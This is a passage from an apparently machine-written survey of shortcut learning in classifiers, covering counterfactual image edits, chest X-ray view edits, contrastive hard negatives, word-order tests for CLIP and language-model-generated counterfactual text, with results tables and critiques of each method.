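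Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation based on a linear model. Suppose that a feature matches the label with probability $\rho$, independently of the other features once the label is known. Logistic regression then gives it a vote of size

$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The classifier adds up the votes and is right if the total for the correct label is positive. Editing a shortcut at random reduces its vote to zero and leaves the other votes unchanged.

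For example, the bird might have a vote of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 1.5. These votes correspond to features that match the label about 88%, 95% and 82% of the time. The table gives the total vote for the correct label when the bird is clear.

| Edited in training | Both shortcuts match | Only background conflicts | Only watermark conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
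| Watermark | 5 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Background | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Editing only the watermark turns correct answers into wrong ones where the background conflicts and a matching watermark had offset it. "Amplified reliance" is a misleading description of this case, because the classifier gives the background the same weight as before. The lowest total still rises, from −2.5 to −1, and editing only the background makes every total positive.

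Alavi tested this on Waterbirds images with an added watermark, using exact edits instead of generated ones. Training with background edits lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the label, and training with watermark edits lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background did. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with background edits, 85.8% with watermark edits and 98.2% with both.

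The losses can be much larger. In an experiment with cats, dogs and eight artificial shortcuts, Alavi edited four of the shortcuts, and accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four conflicted with the label. If a model will be used on such images, better worst-case performance elsewhere does little to offset that loss. Li and colleagues' warning therefore still matters in practice, even if the explanation differs from theirs.

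Alavi is the sole author and discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, design the experiments and interpret the results. The linear argument is easy to check by hand, but the experiments should be independently replicated.

### When the edit misses the shortcut

*Peel, Don't Whack* also compares exact edits with generated ones. In the generated version, a vision-language model captions images the classifier finds difficult and images it classifies confidently. A language model uses the differences between the two sets of captions to list suspected shortcuts. An image editor then tries to remove or add each one, and another model checks the result. The table shows worst-group accuracy and includes group DRO, which uses group labels, for comparison.

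| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 86.3% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 80.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – | 87.6% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | – | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | – | 40.2% |

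In Spawrious, the shortcut is the location. Training on generated edits beat ordinary training on five of the six benchmarks, but group DRO did better on all except the last. The method usually identified the right shortcut, so the weak point was the editing. At most 0.3% of edits damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the check changed the background to the other type.

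Edits that damage the object can do more harm. Alavi edited only the background and, in 5% of edits, deliberately replaced the bird with one of the other class while keeping the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The classifier tolerated more of these errors when Alavi edited both shortcuts. A check on generated images therefore has to confirm that the shortcut has changed and that the label is still correct.

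### Chest X-rays

Both conditions are hard to check in medical images, because most people cannot tell whether an edited X-ray still shows the same disease. In 2025, Cooke, Jung and colleagues presented RoentMod, a model that modifies chest X-rays to reveal shortcuts in the systems that interpret them. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, published in September 2026, groups RoentMod with other text-controlled editors. These editors often also need someone to mark the area to change, which does not work for properties of the whole image, such as the camera view.

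The 2026 study's generator, RadCF, instead takes the view, sex, age and effusion status as separate inputs. It first computes the noise that, combined with the patient's actual properties, would produce the original X-ray. Then it changes one property and generates a new image from the same noise. Reusing the noise is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

The researchers used RadCF to examine classifiers that detect effusion. They selected ten training sets from NIH-14, a public X-ray collection, with the correlation between effusion and view increasing from set to set. The bias level, which ranges from 0.50 to 0.95, is the intended share of effusion cases with the PA view, for which patients usually stand. The other view, AP, is common for patients lying down.

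| Bias level | Images | Effusion rate, AP | Effusion rate, PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4,945 | 9.9% | 17.9% |
| 0.75 | 5,501 | 3.8% | 39.7% |
| 0.95 | 5,904 | 0.6% | 81.0% |

This correlation is the reverse of the one the paper considers plausible in hospitals, where severe effusion makes patients more likely to lie down. It works as an artificial shortcut, but the experiment does not reproduce the clinical one.

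For each test image, the researchers generated a version with the other view and checked whether the effusion prediction changed. The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% at the lowest bias level to 47% at the highest. It stayed flat for ordinary alterations, such as flips and small colour changes, so the rise was not due to a general sensitivity to image changes.

They also measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with an effusion higher than a random image without one. On real images, AUC stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, which the paper presents as evidence that standard metrics miss the shortcut. But a rule that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.96 on the most biased data. The much lower figures suggest that the researchers measured AUC on less biased images or within each view, where it could reveal some of the shortcut's damage.

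A second experiment expanded the training set with X-rays whose view had been changed. It compared this with duplicating the rare combinations of view and effusion, and with ordinary augmentation using crops, rotations and similar changes. All three remedies doubled the training set, so they are compared at equal size. The last two columns are for the highest bias level.

| Training data | Change rate, bias 0.50 | Bias 0.75 | Bias 0.95 | AUC, real images | AUC, edited images |
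|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| View edits | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

View edits kept the change rate low at every bias level. They hardly affected AUC on real images, where duplicating the rare combinations gave a slightly higher AUC. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes almost entirely from edited test images. The change rate for untreated classifiers was unstable, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points across the five training runs at the highest bias level. This is still much smaller than the difference the view edits made.

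If the same generator made both the training and test edits, a classifier could learn to ignore that generator's particular way of changing the view and seem robust without being so on real X-rays. According to the appendix, the researchers therefore made the training edits with one version of RadCF and the test edits with another, which also adapts the part of the model that encodes and reconstructs images. In the main text, however, the training edits come from the second version. Even if the appendix is right, two versions of one model may share errors.

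The edits may also fail to preserve the label. When RadCF changed the view, a separate classifier detected the new view in 99.6% of images but the original effusion status in only 72.6%. Some of these disagreements must be classifier errors, but in others the edit could have altered signs of disease. RadCF's edits were even less reliable when meant to flip the label by adding or removing an effusion. Six independent classifiers detected the intended change in only 32% to 47% of cases.

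All the classifier tests used NIH-14. A test on real X-rays from another hospital, where view and effusion are related differently, would avoid both the circularity and the doubt about the edits.

### Hiding the evidence a model relies on

Human-made drawings provide a test that does not depend on an image editor. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of them, ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and ImageNet-Sketch. The paper's method, Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA), hides parts of the image that the classifier relies on, so that the classifier must learn to use the rest. It does this without a generative model and without requiring researchers to suspect a particular shortcut first.

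For a photograph of a goose, the method picks a similar class, such as a coot. It divides the photograph into regions and repeatedly selects the one whose removal most favours "coot" over "goose". It then weakens the selected regions with a mixture of blur, average colour and coarse image content. The edited image enters training, still labelled "goose", only if it passes two checks. The classifier must still answer "goose", but its margin

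$$m = z_{\text{goose}} - \max_{c\neq\text{goose}} z_c$$

must be smaller than before, where $z_c$ is the score for class *c*.

The hidden region may be a spurious feature or a core one, such as the goose's head. SS-CA treats both alike, assuming that a good classifier should recognise the goose from whatever remains visible. This aim differs from removing a shortcut, and a classifier trained this way could learn a second shortcut.

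The table gives accuracy after ordinary training and after SS-CA, with all models trained on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 71.4% → 77.1% | 31.6% → 49.7% | 33.9% → 38.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.0% → 81.5% | 37.1% → 40.8% | 25.1% → 26.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0% → 78.9% | 36.8% → 38.4% | 25.7% → 26.8% |

Accuracy on the drawings improved for all three models, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. The large gain for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, is harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues kept its image encoder fixed and trained only a new last layer. They used a learning rate so low that the baseline may not have finished learning.

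The paper's own breakdown also suggests that most of that gain came from the mixed filling rather than the choice of regions. Selecting regions by the counterfactual method raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 31.6% to 34.8%, and adding the filling raised it to 49.7%, which is about 15 of the 18 points gained. The breakdown does not include the same filling applied to random regions, which would test how much the search for decisive evidence contributes. SS-CA makes training take about 1.5 times as long, so this comparison would also help show whether the search is worth the extra time.

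## Contrastive pretraining and hard negatives, 2021 to 2026

Many of the networks described so far started from weights learned in an earlier round of training, where a network can also learn shortcuts. Contrastive learning, a common method for this earlier round, uses pairs of examples instead of labels. For images, a program makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph, for instance by changing the crop and colours. The two copies form a positive pair, and copies of different photographs form negative pairs. An encoder, the network that turns an image into a vector, learns to make the vectors similar for positive pairs and dissimilar for negative ones.

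The standard loss is called InfoNCE. For an image *x* (the anchor), its positive $x^+$ and *m* negatives $x_i^-$, it is

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}},$$

where the encoder *f* outputs vectors of length 1 and $\tau$ is the temperature. This is the ordinary classification loss for picking the positive out of *m* + 1 candidates. The loss that PairCFR applied to edited reviews is a close relative.

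Suppose an encoder represents only colour, so two images have a similarity of 1 if their colours match and 0 otherwise. The anchor is a photograph of a red car, its positive is another crop of the same photograph, and there are three negatives.

| Red negatives | Loss at $\tau$ = 0.5 | Loss at $\tau$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

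If none of the three negatives is red, an encoder that relies on colour already has a low loss, and learning about shapes would hardly reduce it. If all three are red, that encoder does no better than guessing at random among the four candidates, and it can improve only by using something other than colour. The program can also change the colours of each copy at random, which is in effect a label-preserving edit, so that colour no longer identifies the positive.

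### Trading one feature for another

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) proves that an encoder can reach the lowest possible contrastive loss while suppressing a feature, meaning that its outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. The proof is for idealised data, with independent, evenly distributed features and unlimited negatives. Under the same conditions, an encoder that distinguishes the feature can also reach the lowest loss. Better optimisation therefore cannot rule out suppression, just as more labelled data cannot separate two perfectly correlated cues.

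They then trained 33 encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images that each have one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. To measure what each encoder had kept, they froze it and fitted a linear classifier for each feature. Encoders with lower InfoNCE loss did better on colour and worse on shape and texture. Across seven encoders trained on photographs with a digit pasted on top, lower loss was also associated with better recognition of the digit and worse recognition of the photographed object.

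A hard negative is one that closely resembles the anchor. Robinson and colleagues made the task harder by sampling more hard negatives and by lowering the temperature, which concentrates the loss on the most similar negatives. With either change, the encoder represented shape and texture better but colour worse. A second proof explains this trade-off by showing that if the anchor, the positive and all the negatives share a feature, every encoder that minimises the idealised loss suppresses that feature. In the example above, using only red negatives would teach the encoder about shape but make it suppress colour.

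Their remedy, implicit feature modification, changes the encoder's outputs instead of the images. It moves each negative's vector towards the anchor and the positive's vector away from it, which raises the negatives' similarities by $\varepsilon$ and lowers the positive's by the same amount. Training minimises the average of the ordinary loss and this altered one. With $s_+$ and $s_i$ for the original similarities, the altered loss simplifies to

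$$\log\Big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i - s_+)/\tau}\Big).$$

This equals the ordinary loss with each negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, that is about 1.5 times at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 times at 0.05. The formula requires a wider margin between the positive and the negatives without singling out any feature, although Robinson and colleagues describe the method as removing the features that the encoder currently uses. An encoder can perhaps reach the wider margin more easily by using several features at once.

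On Trifeature, the method improved the linear classifiers for colour, shape and texture at the same time, at all three temperatures tested. Gains on real images were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On medical images from patients with chronic lung disease, the share of variance explained in one measure of lung function rose from 0.57 to 0.62, but the gains on other outcomes were smaller and not all statistically significant. None of these was an OOD test. The results indicate that the encoder kept more information, but a later classifier may not use it well.

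### Pairing examples that the first model separates

When class labels are available, researchers can choose the pairs to counter a particular shortcut. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, did this without group labels for the training data. They first train a network in the ordinary way, with early stopping or a strong weight penalty so that it doesn't memorise the exceptions. Because this network relies on the shortcut, its predictions (or clusters of its representations) roughly indicate the spurious feature. A second network then trains on an ordinary classification loss plus a contrastive loss with these pairs:

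- positives have the same class as the anchor but a different prediction from the first network;
- negatives have a different class but the same prediction.

On Waterbirds, the anchor might be a waterbird on water. Its positives are mostly waterbirds on land, which the first network mistook for landbirds, and its negatives are mostly landbirds on water. Because the anchor shares its background with most of the negatives and few of the positives, the second network cannot use the background to tell positives from negatives.

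The table gives worst-group accuracy. This version of Colored MNIST has five classes and five colours, and colour matches class in 99.5% of training images.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
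| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 69.8% |

Correct-N-Contrast came within about one point of group DRO on all four datasets, but its average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 81.7% on CivilComments. Just Train Twice reached a similar worst-group accuracy on CivilComments while keeping its average at 91.1%, so it looks like the better choice there.

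The most informative experiment changed how the pairs were chosen and kept the contrastive loss.

| Choice of pairs | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives by class only | 62.3% | 61.5% |
| Negatives by class only | 82.2% | 79.2% |
| Negatives by prediction only | 86.1% | 75.0% |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5% | 88.8% |

Nearly all the improvement on Waterbirds came from the pairing, since contrastive training with pairs chosen by class alone did no better than ordinary training. Compared with training on class-only pairs, the full method also removed almost all the estimated information about the background from the representations on Waterbirds, and just over half of the estimated information about gender on CelebA. Last-layer retraining, by contrast, leaves the background information in the representation and reweights it.

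Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They measure the average distance between representations of same-class examples from different groups, and prove that a class's worst-group loss exceeds its average loss by at most a multiple of this distance plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. The bound is weak for very small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land, the second term alone is about 73% of the largest possible loss at 95% confidence.

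The method depends on how well the first network reveals the shortcut. Its predictions matched the background in 94.7% of cases on Waterbirds and gender in 84.0% on CelebA, which was evidently enough for the method to work. On Colored MNIST, when the researchers started from the true colours and replaced a quarter of them with random ones, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 53.2%.

### Captions in the wrong order

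CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the contrastive loss to images and their captions. One encoder processes the images and another processes the text. Training raises the similarity between each image and its own caption relative to the mismatched pairs in the batch. A user can then classify a photograph without training on labelled examples, by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".

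The other captions in a batch usually describe very different scenes, so an encoder can identify an image's caption from a few nouns. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, argue that ignoring word order is therefore a shortcut. To test how much retrieval depends on order, they shuffled all the words in the captions of COCO, the collection of everyday photographs used earlier for edited images. CLIP still ranked the right caption first for 34.1% of 5,000 images, compared with 50.3% for intact captions. The paper calls such losses marginal, which understates a drop of a third, but most of the performance clearly did not require word order.

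The ARO benchmark directly tests sensitivity to word order. In one part, a model receives an image and chooses between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the second, the correct caption describes two objects, such as a crouched cat and an open door, and the wrong caption swaps their adjectives. The other two parts mix the correct caption with four scrambled versions, so chance accuracy is 20% instead of 50%.

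NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on COCO with reordered captions as hard negatives. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases in each caption $T_i$ to make a wrong caption $T_i^-$. With *s* for the similarity between an image $I_i$ and a caption, the loss for the image becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(I_i,T_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(I_i,T_j)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(I_i,T_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

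An encoder that ignores word order gives $T_i$ and $T_i^-$ the same score, so its loss cannot fall below log 2. Each batch also includes photographs similar to those already in it, with their captions.

| Test | CLIP | Fine-tuned on COCO only | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| Order, COCO captions | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Order, Flickr30k captions | 59% | 50% | 91% |
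| ImageNet classification | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Right caption ranked first, COCO | 50% | 59% | 56% |

The middle column is the fair baseline, because fine-tuning on COCO changes the scores even without hard negatives. NegCLIP scored 18 points higher than this baseline on relations and 6 points higher on attributes, but slightly lower on the standard tasks.

The average for relations gives each of the 48 relations equal weight, so it obscures NegCLIP's failure on the two most common ones. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up nearly two thirds of the test cases, and NegCLIP scored 50% on both, no better than chance. On "behind" it scored 29%, down from CLIP's 56%. Its biggest gains came on relations such as "wearing", where it rose from 47% to 99%. A model can reject "the shirt is wearing the man" without using the image, but it needs the image to tell which side of a tree a dog is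 on.

### Tests that a blind model can pass

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this weakness with two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar. Each model chose the caption it scored higher. Without seeing any image, these models beat the best of 17 CLIP models on 9 of 10 existing tasks. Rule-based programs had written the wrong captions, which included unnatural phrases such as "olives and grapes inside a plate". Models could therefore reject wrong captions from the text alone, a shortcut of the same kind as the give-away words in SNLI.

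Their replacement benchmark, also called SugarCrepe, has 7,512 examples based on COCO. ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible wrong captions, and people removed those that happened to fit the image. To balance the remaining bias, the researchers calculated how much higher each of the two text-only models scored the right caption than the wrong one, and used the two differences to place each example on a grid. They then kept equal numbers of examples from each pair of cells symmetric about the origin. As a result, for every example in which a text-only model scores the right caption higher, there is another in which it scores the wrong one higher by about as much.

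The researchers compared fine-tuning with and without hard negatives on both kinds of test. For the older kind in the table, they reconstructed the test themselves from COCO captions, using the published rules.

| Fine-tuning on COCO | Replaced words, old | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, old | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 75.7% | 80.8% | 71.6% | 63.3% |
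| Ordinary captions only | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| With replaced-word negatives | 94.5% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 74.9% |
| With swapped-word negatives | 82.9% | 85.5% | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 95.3% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.5% |

Training with swapped-word negatives added 25.7 points on the old swap test and 5.4 on SugarCrepe's. Replaced-word negatives added 17.4 points on the old replacement test and 3.5 on SugarCrepe's. In both cases, about four fifths of the apparent gain disappeared on the newer test. Training on ordinary captions alone had already raised accuracy on SugarCrepe's swap test by 7.6 points, more than the hard negatives then added.

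Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit artifacts, and the pattern fits that explanation well. The remaining gains suggest that hard negatives also taught the models something useful. SugarCrepe may still contain text cues that neither blind model detects. The balancing step forces both blind models to score about 50% on the final version, so their failure does not show that every text-only model would fail.

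### Rejecting harmless rewordings

If every edited caption in training is false, a model can lower its loss by detecting signs of editing instead of comparing the caption with the image, even when the edits are fluent. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this with hard positives, small edits that leave the caption true. Hard negatives and hard positives correspond to the label-flipping and label-preserving edits used for text classifiers.

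For the caption "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". The researchers wrote fixed substitutes for 14 relations and 24 attributes, which gave 27,443 such examples. Another 28,748 examples swap two phrases, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open door and the crouched cat".

A model passes an example if it scores both true captions above the false one. Kamath and colleagues call it brittle on an example if the false caption scores between the two true ones. In the remaining examples, the false caption scores highest. Random ranking would produce each outcome a third of the time. The table shows the results for replaced words. DAC-LLM is an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP with hard negatives and longer captions from a language model. The last two rows show the researchers' own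 models.

| Model | Original caption beats false one | Both true captions beat it | False caption in between | False caption first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% | 30.0% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% | 26.4% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% | 11.0% |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Hard negatives and positives | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% | 25.1% |

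DAC-LLM does far better than CLIP in the first column but only slightly better in the second. In 38.7% of examples, it ranked the false caption below the original but above the harmless rewording. Its average similarity scores follow the same order, at 0.160 for original captions, 0.134 for false ones and 0.131 for rewordings. CLIP's corresponding averages were 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229.

Hard-negative training increased brittleness in 10 of 14 comparisons between CLIP and seven fine-tuned models, though Kamath and colleagues write that it did so in almost all cases. In 11 of the 14, the fine-tuned model ranked both true captions above the false one more often than CLIP did. Hard negatives therefore usually helped somewhat on this stricter test, but by much less than on the older tests.

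To add hard positives to training, the researchers used the language model Llama 2 to reword 591,753 COCO captions without changing their meaning. They trained on the reworded captions, the originals and an equal number of hard negatives. Adding hard positives raised the pass rate on replaced-word examples from 55.7% with hard negatives alone to 58.0%, and cut brittleness from 21.0% to 16.9%. The pass rate on reordered phrases rose from 60.5% to 61.1%. People scored 97% and 100%, respectively, so most of the gap between the model and people remains.

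Models trained on only one type of rewording did worse on the other type than the model trained on both. The model trained only on reordered phrases passed 51.6% of the replaced-word examples, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both. The model trained only on replaced words passed 55.6% of the reordered examples, compared with 61.1%. Kamath and colleagues also report that looser paraphrases make brittleness worse, but their numbers are mixed. Adding paraphrases to one earlier method lowered brittleness from 39.9% to 29.8% on replaced words and raised it from 20.8% to 22.8% on reordered phrases.

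### How much broad data solves

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs and was unusually robust on shifted versions of ImageNet. One could therefore argue that broad enough pretraining data make special pairs and losses unnecessary. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested possible causes of this robustness one at a time. Its experiments ruled out training set size, language supervision and the contrastive loss as explanations for the large gain. Replacing ImageNet images with YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that the training distribution is the dominant factor and that other factors play little or no role.

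*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the source of CLIP's robustness an open question, since CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in its loss, its data and its use of captions as labels. But if the 2022 conclusion is right, it supports changing the data more than leaving them alone, because robustness then depends on where the images come from, and adding more images is not enough.

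The CounterAnimal test (Wang et al., 2024) measures whether models still rely on shortcuts after this broad pretraining. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature app iNaturalist, divided into those with a common background and those with an uncommon one, such as a polar bear on grass. Every CLIP model tested in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) had accuracy more than five percentage points lower on the uncommon backgrounds than on the common ones.

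That gap looks like the Waterbirds problem, but the photographs are natural, and those with unusual backgrounds may differ in other ways. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* also tested the models with OCCAM, a method that separates the object from its background before classifying it. For two large models the gaps stayed at about 10 and 6 points, so the background cannot be their only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) masks groups of related pixels to see which ones affect a prediction, and attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. The objection that the gap has other causes is convincing for the models that still showed it without the background. For the others, CounterAnimal may still measure reliance on the background, as intended. *SwordBench* uses the common photographs for training and the uncommon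 ones for testing, so its results on this dataset may reflect the same mix of causes.

*From What to How* (2025) tested how well models distinguish real examples of a class from images that contain a cue for the class but not the class itself. CLIP was more robust to these spurious cues than linear classifiers were, and larger CLIP models did better. CLIP was considerably worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text that appears in the image.

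Scale has improved models' use of word order much less. Hsieh and colleagues tested four models from DataComp, a project that builds pretraining sets of different sizes. Between the smallest set, with 13 million pairs, and the largest, with 13 billion, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 95.5% on replaced objects but only from 50.8% to 65.0% on swapped objects, where people score 99%. The larger set was also used to train a larger network, so the extra data account for only part of each gain. The difference between the two tests would be expected if web captions, however numerous, seldom require a model to use word order.

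CLIP's encoders may still capture some of the information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the failure to the comparison between image and text, not to either encoder alone. If so, CLIP resembles the Waterbirds networks that represented the bird but gave it too little weight, and a fairly small correction might help.

Negation is a similar case. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that captions such as "a dog not on the grass" are rare on the internet, and that even large CLIP models give this caption nearly the same representation as "a dog on the grass". Researchers have tried to correct this by fine-tuning models on synthetic captions that contain negations, but according to the paper, some of these models collapsed and began to match captions with unrelated images.

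## Counterfactual text written by language models, 2021 to 2026

Editing text by hand is slow, and human editors tend to repeat the same kinds of change. Joshi and He suggested that language models could supply more varied edits. Models are also cheaper than people, but their edits may fail to change the label, and checking every edit by hand would cancel much of the saving.

Most pipelines take a labelled text through steps like these:

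1. A program chooses which words to change, or which to keep.
2. A language model writes several new versions meant to have a different label.
3. A classifier or a person checks the label of each version and discards the failures.
4. A similarity measure removes versions that have strayed too far from the original.

In "a dull film with a fine cast", the first step might select "dull". The model might then propose "thrilling", "slow", and a new sentence praising another film. The label check should reject "slow", and the similarity check should reject the new sentence.

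Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes small edits of a requested kind, such as a negation. It doesn't aim for a particular label, so people have to label the results. AutoCAD (2022) uses a classifier to find the words that a prediction depends on, then generates replacements that fit a different label. A classifier that has learned a shortcut may select spurious words, such as "horror", and replacing those would not change the true label.

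In *DISCO* (2022), GPT-3 rewrites phrases in NLI sentence pairs, and a second model trained on the task filters the results. The paper compares this with WaNLI, a set of NLI examples that people and GPT-3 wrote together. DISCO's data raised the accuracy of a WaNLI-trained model by more than 30% on human-edited pairs, but only marginally on counterfactual versions of WaNLI's own examples. The paper concludes that the filtering is essential, but this comparison cannot isolate the filter's effect because the two datasets' examples were also written differently. The tests also use counterfactual pairs, which resemble DISCO's training data.

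### How far an edit should go

NeuroCounterfactuals, the generator that Howard and colleagues built for film reviews, chooses the words to keep instead of the words to change. A tool linked to ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts, picks out noun phrases such as "film" and "source material". These describe the subject of a sentence without expressing an opinion. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence. A search procedure looks for the text *y* that maximises

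$$p(y\mid x) - \lambda\sum_j (1 - C_j),$$

where *x* is the opening kept from the original, $C_j$ is 1 if *y* contains the *j*-th phrase and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is large.

The looser edit keeps only the first word of the original, while the tighter edit keeps the longest opening that a sentiment classifier rates as neutral. In one original, a player who had rented a Dreamcast console couldn't wait to buy the game for the PS2. The tighter edit changes only the ending, to "can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox". The looser edit is "Unfortunately it's not nearly as good as the dreamcast ps2 version."

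Howard and colleagues compared these with two programs that make minimal edits and with the crowd workers' edits from 2019. In the table, each row after the first adds 2,203 edits to the same 8,173 original sentences. The scores are the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Source of edits | Edit distance | Human-edited reviews | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
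| No edits | – | 92.1% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Deleting or replacing key words | 8 | 91.9% | 77.0% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| Swapping key words for antonyms | 13 | 94.2% | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, tighter | 48 | 94.8% | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, looser | 89 | 93.4% | 78.9% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| Crowd workers | 20 | 96.1% | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

On the three datasets from other sources, both versions of NeuroCounterfactuals did better than both minimal-edit programs. This does not prove that minimal edits are worse in themselves. The crowd workers also made small changes, and training on their edits was better on Twitter, equal on Amazon and slightly worse on Yelp. The programs' edits often failed to change the review's opinion. For example, swapping "unfortunately" for "fortunately" in the Dreamcast review left it favourable. Larger edits may have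 helped mainly because they gave the generator more ways to change the opinion.

Edits can also be too loose. Howard and colleagues generated several candidates for each sentence and compared training on those most and least similar to the original. The most similar gave higher accuracy on both Amazon (92.0% against 91.5%) and Twitter (77.7% against 77.0%). Dropping the requirement to reuse the original's noun phrases lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews.

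The improvements over training without edits were small, ranging from less than 0.1 to 1.5 points on the three outside datasets. The table does not include a model trained on 2,203 additional ordinary sentences, so it does not show that edits are better than an equal amount of unedited data. The paper reports larger gains on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, but the GPT-2 generators had been trained on all of SST-2, including its test sentences.

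### Borrowing words from other texts

Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) tried to get more varied edits with *CORE*, which gives the generator phrases from real text. For a negative review, CORE searches about eight million sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb for ones that could help reverse the opinion. It extracts keywords from those sentences and asks GPT-3 to use them in editing the review. The prompt contains the instructions Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers, plus four worked examples.

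CORE's search model is trained with a contrastive loss in which a text's human-written counterfactual is the positive and a paraphrase is the negative. The model therefore learns to find sentences on a similar subject with a different label. For film reviews, this training required the 1,700 human edits from 2019, so CORE still needed human editors.

The retrieved words make the edits less predictable. When a premise gave someone's taxes as 135 dollars, GPT-3 alone changed the hypothesis "My taxes are $135" to "My taxes are not $135", while CORE changed it to "My taxes are probably over $135". An automatic classifier of edit types found negation in about 15% of GPT-3's NLI edits and 7% of CORE's.

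Dixit and colleagues added equal numbers of examples from different sources to the full IMDb training set and trained DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT.

| 1,700 added examples | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Experts' edits of IMDb |
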